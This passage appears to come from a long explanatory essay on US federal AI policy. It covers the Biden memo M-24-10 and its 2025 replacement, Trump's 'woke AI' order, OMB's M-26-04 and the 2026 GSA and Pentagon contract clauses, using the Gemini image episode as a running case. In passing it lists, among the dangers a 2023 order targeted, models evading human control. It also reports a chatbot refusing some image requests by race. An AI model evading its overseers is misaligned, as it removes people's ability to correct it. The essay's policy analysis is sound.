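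M-24-10 also did not apply to a chatbot that Google offered to the public, because it set rules for federal agencies. *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance* (Mondaq, 2024), a law firm's analysis, concluded that it had "no legal effect on the private sector". Even if an agency had used Gemini to illustrate a leaflet, the minimum practices for rights-impacting AI would not normally have applied, because the picture would not have been the basis for a decision about anyone.

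Executive Order 14110 placed one direct duty on companies by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The order defined these models by their potential for serious harm, such as helping people make weapons, enabling cyberattacks or evading human control. Reporting on these dangers gave Google no reason to add ethnicities to users' image requests.

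The critics' best evidence is a less prominent passage about generative AI, which produces text and images. It required OMB to give agencies recommendations on "testing and safeguards against discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". OMB then encouraged agencies to require vendors by contract to share test results on such outputs. That advice did concern what models produce, and a company that hoped to sell to the government had a reason to take it seriously.

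Still, it was only advice, and OMB's final version came too late to affect Gemini's launch. It also would not have favoured a picture of a Black Founding Father, which is misleading by ordinary standards. M-24-10 even treated censorship as a danger, and the first item on its list of rights-impacting uses was AI that blocks, removes or limits the reach of protected speech.

### The Republican case

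In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party instead wanted AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

In a December 2024 report, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. They treated the administration's work on bias and misinformation as part of that effort. On 13 March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, asking for their communications with the administration. He wanted to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

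This argument is stronger as a claim about informal pressure than about binding rules. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Companies that hope to avoid regulation may do more than the law requires, so government rules for agencies can influence them without binding them. The analysis on Mondaq found no legal effect on private firms, but warned them that M-24-10 might be "a sign of things to come".

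Conservatives also had grounds for saying that the rules favored one political side. "Equity" was a contested political goal, and M-24-10 required agencies to reduce some disparities that were not illegal. Anyone who thinks the government should go no further than existing discrimination law could reasonably object. But the rules mainly covered decisions about benefits, policing, jobs and housing, and objections to how agencies make those decisions do not explain why Gemini generated an image of a female pope.

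Defenders could also point out that the rules protected everyone. Federal discrimination law covers white people as well as Black people, so a benefits system that treated white applicants worse because of their race would have failed the same test. The criticism is strongest against the special attention M-24-10 gave to "underserved communities", which was less even-handed.

Jordan's letters show that a year after Google paused Gemini's images, the committee was still looking for proof that officials had coerced AI companies. The published rules are weak evidence of coercion, while a message from an official asking Google for more diverse pictures would be strong evidence.

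### The repeal

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110 and two of Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which contained the definition of algorithmic discrimination that M-24-10 used. M-24-10 itself initially remained in place. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that two acts of Congress had also told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so a new administration could not simply eliminate such guidance.

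Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made the complaint about chatbots' politics federal policy, but did not define ideological bias or provide a test for it. It also made "human flourishing", a phrase from the party platform, an aim of American AI policy. It gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI.

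OMB issued the replacements on 3 April, ten days late. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22 covers their purchases of it. The White House said the memos would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while keeping strong protections for privacy and civil rights.

Friedler and Selbst compared M-24-10 with M-25-21 and found more continuity than they expected. Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, which gives her a stake in finding that much of it was kept. But the text of M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), largely supports their finding. The table follows their comparison, with some details from the memoranda.

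| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI | Merged and renamed |
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Required | Required, in less detail | Kept |
| Disparities between groups | Test for them and reduce harmful ones | Monitor for possible violations of civil rights law | Narrowed |
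| The words "equity" and "bias" | Used | Absent | Dropped |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Not required outside pilot programmes | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate | Kept |
| Education and elections | On the lists of presumed risky uses | Not on the list | Dropped |
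| Ending use that breaks the rules | Required | Required | Kept |

M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, so some of the missing language may have been cut just for length. Friedler and Selbst think the change on discrimination was deliberate, and it is hard to explain otherwise why "equity" and "bias" disappeared completely. M-24-10 had covered harmful disparities whether or not they broke the law, while M-25-21 mentions only unlawful discrimination. Later that April, Trump signed an order rejecting disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects even without intent.

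Nobody had programmed the fraud software in the example to produce the gap between 2 and 6 percent, so an agency following M-25-21 might conclude that the gap was lawful and leave it alone. Black applicants whom the software wrongly flagged could still appeal, but the agency would no longer have to tell them that AI had been involved. Without that notice, they might not know what had gone wrong, which would make the right to appeal less useful.

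M-25-21 also did little about the complaint in Executive Order 14179. None of its seven minimum practices for high-impact AI involves testing for political slant. The administration had weakened the rules on algorithmic bias, but it did not write any against political slant until Executive Order 14319 in July 2025.

### State laws and "false results"

Repealing the federal rules left state laws in place. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at such laws. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) treats Colorado's law as a source of ideological bias, arguing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

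The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Trump accusing some states of trying to embed DEI in AI models and adding "Remember Black George Washington?", a reference to Gemini's images. But Gemini had produced such images, and Google had paused them, three months before Colorado passed its law. The law as passed mainly covered AI that helps decide who gets things like jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. It generally exempted chatbots that only answer questions, provided that their usage policies prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. That condition gives critics some basis for saying that the law reached speech, but it did not require AI to change the race of historical figures.

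The argument about false results is more serious for predictions. A lender's model might correctly predict that 5 percent of applicants in one group will default and 10 percent in another. If the lender rejects everyone above a certain level of risk, it will probably reject a larger share of the second group. A law requiring equal approval rates would pressure the lender to make that group's risk scores falsely low. The lender could instead keep the scores and set a different cut-off for each group, but it would then be openly treating people differently by group.

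Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and it did not require equal approval rates. The order quoted this definition without the word "unlawful". American disparate-impact law generally lets a business defend a practice that it can show is necessary, unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve as well, so a lender with accurate predictions would often have a defence. The fraud software's extra flags on honest Black applicants, by contrast, were errors, and removing them would make its results more accurate. Whether a discrimination rule conflicts with accuracy depends on whether the disparity comes from the model's mistakes or from real differences between groups.

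Colorado's law had not taken effect when Trump signed the December order, and the state legislature had postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The claim that the law would force false results was therefore a prediction, and the White House gave no example of a model that had changed a true answer to comply.

The order put indirect pressure on states, because an executive order cannot strike down a state law. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". States with laws that the department judged too onerous could lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring models to alter truthful outputs. The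 order also called for a bill in Congress to override conflicting state laws, but said the bill should not override otherwise lawful rules on how states themselves buy and use AI.

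## How the 2025 order turned the complaints into contract terms

Executive Order 14319 brought the complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini into federal contracting. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, describes the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

### Who shaped the order

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's "AI czar", designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Both men had come to focus on preventing episodes like Gemini's, as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports.

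They had help from Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigns against DEI in colleges and workplaces. Sacks wrote on X that when colleagues asked him to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". In City Journal, Rufo recalled that Sacks had asked him a few weeks earlier how to define "woke AI" and which principles would keep the government from buying it. Neither man has said which sentences of the order Rufo wrote, if any.

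Rufo argued that AI companies deliberately choose the values in their models. He cited the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude, which he said drew on the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and on critical race theory. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, had said much the same about Google in December 2024. He called the Black George Washington "100% intentional" and blamed "squads" of employees who write and encode such policies.

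### Two principles and an exception

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only LLMs built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, objectivity and scientific inquiry, and make clear when reliable information is missing or contradictory.

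The second is ideological neutrality. An LLM must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them.

Under the exception, a Labor Department employee who asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage can get a one-sided answer, because the prompt called for one. A developer can also keep a standing instruction with a political slant if users can easily read it. The order directs OMB to let vendors show their judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, concluded that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only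 requires developers to disclose deliberate steering. His reading is slightly generous, since the order attaches the exception to the rule for developers and not to the ban on manipulated responses. But the wording of the instructions to OMB supports his reading, because it describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments".

The rule for developers also covers only what they do on purpose. Much of the political lean that researchers have measured in models seems to come from the training text, so it may be unintentional.

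The order's opening section has a much angrier tone than its rules. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said in the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) that two different people might have written them. He also noted that the definitions section defines neither "woke" nor "DEI", though the opening section lists what DEI "includes" in AI, from distorting facts about race or sex to incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The last item is hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle, which would require a model to explain the research on unconscious bias accurately, and doing so would incorporate the concept.

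### The order's three examples

The order's opening section gives three examples of bad outputs without naming a company. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Gemini, the most famous case, did all of this in February 2024. Meta's image tool made some of the same mistakes.

The order describes those pictures accurately, but its explanation of them is more doubtful. It attributes them to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. In both accounts, Google trained for diversity on purpose, but "prioritize" also implies that it weighed accuracy against diversity and chose diversity. The public evidence points to a rule without the necessary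 exceptions and doesn't show that anyone made that choice.

Andreessen's version is less accurate. He described an override that "literally" required everybody to be Black, but the instructions a user extracted from Gemini called for variety, and some of the kings of England it drew were white.

In the second example, "another AI model" refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot did this in Fox News Digital's tests. Copilot is the better match if "another" means a different model from the first, but it could just as well be Gemini if the drafters were only listing incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), repeats the other two examples but omits this one without explanation. The omission is odd because this example is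 the closest of the three to ordinary racial discrimination.

The third example is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The example matches Gemini's answer about Caitlyn Jenner, and Built In's *Is Your Chatbot Really ‘Woke’?* attributes it to Gemini. The order does not mention that Musk's Grok gave nearly the same answer.

The order's three examples could all describe Gemini, although a reader could easily assume they involved three different models. They were also about 17 months old by July 2025, and Google had brought back images of people with a new model in August 2024. By the time of the order, researchers had measured a leftward lean in most leading chatbots. The order cites none of this research, which would have been better evidence about the products agencies could buy.

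### What M-26-04 asks vendors for

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title and that the guidance reads like rules for high-risk contracts. M-26-04's version of the neutrality principle bars manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas" but omits the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order. An agency that copies its contract terms from M-26-04 will therefore have a rule that applies equally to right-wing dogmas.

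Agencies must request at least four things from anyone selling an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, usually with its training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with state or foreign rules. It can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. M-26-04 gives "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of such a test, the same method that the conservative complaints of early 2023 relied on.

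How much an agency requests depends on how it will use the tool. M-26-04 notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. M-26-04 expires two years after it was issued unless OMB decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them.

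### The Founding Fathers under the new rules

Suppose the National Park Service had bought the original version of Gemini under these rules. An employee asks it for a picture of the Founding Fathers for a leaflet, and it returns a group that includes a Black man and a white woman.

The order may not cover the picture, its best-known example. It applies to LLMs, which it defines as models that give natural-language responses. Gemini's language model fits that definition, but Imagen 2, which generated the picture, does not. The mistake probably happened when a language model added ethnicities to the request, so the Park Service would have a good argument that the order applied. Its argument would be weaker for a stand-alone image generator. M-26-04 tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools only "where practicable", and only to decide which documents to request.

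If the order applies, the picture fails the truth-seeking principle because it is historically inaccurate. Google could object that the principle's first sentence covers prompts "seeking factual information or analysis" and that a request for a picture seeks neither, but that defence would be weak for a picture meant for a history leaflet.

The neutrality requirement is easier to satisfy. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity and gender reflects a judgment about representation, and Google would have added it deliberately. But if Google showed users the instruction, the judgment would be "readily accessible". Rozenshtein used the Gemini episode to make this point, concluding that a developer who discloses its system prompt counts as ideologically neutral. The Park Service's picture would still be wrong, even though the disclosure complied. A request for a firefighter involves no historical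 fact, so Google could disclose the instruction and keep varying the people.

The Park Service might not learn of the instruction before buying, because system prompts are not among the four minimum items. A general summary of Gemini's training could easily leave out a rule about ethnicity. The employee who received the picture would be more likely to catch the problem and report it.

Google would then have a reasonable period to fix the fault. If it did not, the agency could end the contract and charge Google the cost of removing the system. In 2024 Google paused the feature within days, so the contract would probably have survived. The order would not have changed what the public saw, because it covers only the models that agencies buy. Rozenshtein pointed out that a company could sell the government one version and offer everyone else another.

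### The contract language of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, had to turn the principles into a clause that vendors would sign. A draft from June 2026 barred manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma". According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft also listed ways developers might introduce it, including their choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

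An industry coalition objected that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is much milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make its LLM prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25 percent of the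 value of the affected order.

But GSA kept some strong powers. The government can test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the LLM at any time. Vendors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the removal of the old wording with "Hallelujah" and said it showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the executive order still binds agencies and that vendors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request.

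The Pentagon kept closer to the original language. On 20 October, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the military services that complying with the order and M-26-04 was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates he attached. Officials use one to choose how much disclosure to require, another to tell bidders what to submit, and a third to write the principles into the contract. They can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase.

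GSA planned to add its own clause to its main set of standing contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, was to follow.

### Whether a model can be neutral

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard". Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, said companies would struggle to comply because models reflect all the contradictions and biases of the language they learn from. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counted as political.

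Rufo partly agrees. He wrote that "the choice of values is inevitable" and that the only question is which values programmers select. He also praised the order for favouring models that are "aligned with America's national interests", which is not a neutral standard.

The best reply is that the order doesn't demand perfection. It requires OMB to account for technical limits and avoid over-prescription, and GSA now asks only for reasonable efforts. OpenAI said its existing work on objectivity made ChatGPT consistent with the order. A contract can also reasonably ask for a degree of balance, because people can measure it, for example by comparing paired requests or by asking liberals and conservatives to rate the same answers.

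Measurement does not settle Sahota's example, though. If one party's supporters rejected the measles vaccine, an accurate answer would please the other party's supporters more. The order does not specify what a model should do when truth-seeking and neutrality conflict, but its emphasis on scientific inquiry suggests that accuracy should take priority.

### Grok and the charge of one-sidedness

All three of the order's examples offended conservatives. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the ideologies it targeted. Tech Policy Press accused the administration of redefining neutrality "through a political lens". The order does not mention Grok's antisemitic posts from earlier that month, and NPR noted that few right-wing commentators had responded to them. Days after the posts, Grok's developer, xAI, won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Google,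 Anthropic and OpenAI won similar ones.

Defenders can answer that the examples have no legal force and that the rules apply to any ideology. M-26-04's wording strengthens that answer, but the answer also depends on agencies enforcing the rules evenly. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, doubts that they do. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint from civil society groups, including her own, that Grok violated the order by promoting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust denial. The Pentagon nevertheless offered Grok on a platform open to more than 3 million people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote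 that the administration had not acted as of March 2026.

The defense available for Gemini is also available for Grok. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so it could argue that it meets the neutrality principle. Holocaust denial would still clearly violate the truth-seeking principle.

Some conservatives thought the order was too weak. The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025) argued that it should have named disparate impact, because bias audits based on that legal theory can train algorithms to produce equal outcomes. But Trump had already rejected disparate impact in an April 2025 order, and those audits mostly concern decisions about people, not what a chatbot writes.

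### Who checks the vendors

Hickok's main criticism of M-26-04 is that vendors evaluate themselves. OMB did not set a minimum level of detail for vendors' documents or repeat an earlier memorandum's call for independent evaluation. A company can choose benchmarks on which its model does well. Hickok also objects that complaints about bad outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest.

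Hickok is right about the testing but only partly right about the complaints, because M-26-04 also requires agencies to set up processes for their own staff to report violations. GSA's clause partly addresses the criticism about testing too, since the government can now run its own tests, although nothing requires it to.

Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable" and most of the leading developers already had contracts. xAI's contract, signed in September 2025, runs for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. The gap should narrow because M-26-04 directs agencies to add the terms before using any option to extend a contract.

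### Room for political pressure

Secreto compared the order to Chinese censorship, calling it a "softer but still coercive route" that would push companies to censor themselves to keep federal money. Brookings asked whether a model that criticised Trump would violate the rules, and argued that leaving "DEI" undefined lets officials reinterpret it politically. On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey called the effort "patently unconstitutional" in a letter urging Google to fight it (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

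Chilson rejected the comparison with China because the order does not require or forbid any particular output. Rozenshtein answered the constitutional objection by explaining that the government may choose a viewpoint when it buys something for its own use. He cited *Rust v. Sullivan*, the 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that they did not include abortion counselling. The Center for Democracy and Technology countered that the government may not use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract. The order is easier to defend against that objection because it covers only models the government buys. Rozenshtein thought a challenge would be stronger if the order changed how models respond to users outside the government, but he considered that unlikely because a company can easily give different customers different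 system prompts.

Informal pressure is harder to rule out. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the final GSA clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever views an administration dislikes. Republicans had made a similar accusation against Biden's officials. This clause gives agencies a more direct means of pressure than M-24-10 did, because they can suspend a chatbot over its content without defining what counts as ideological. Publishing the test questions in advance would remove much of that discretion. The June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret until it took action against a vendor over bias.
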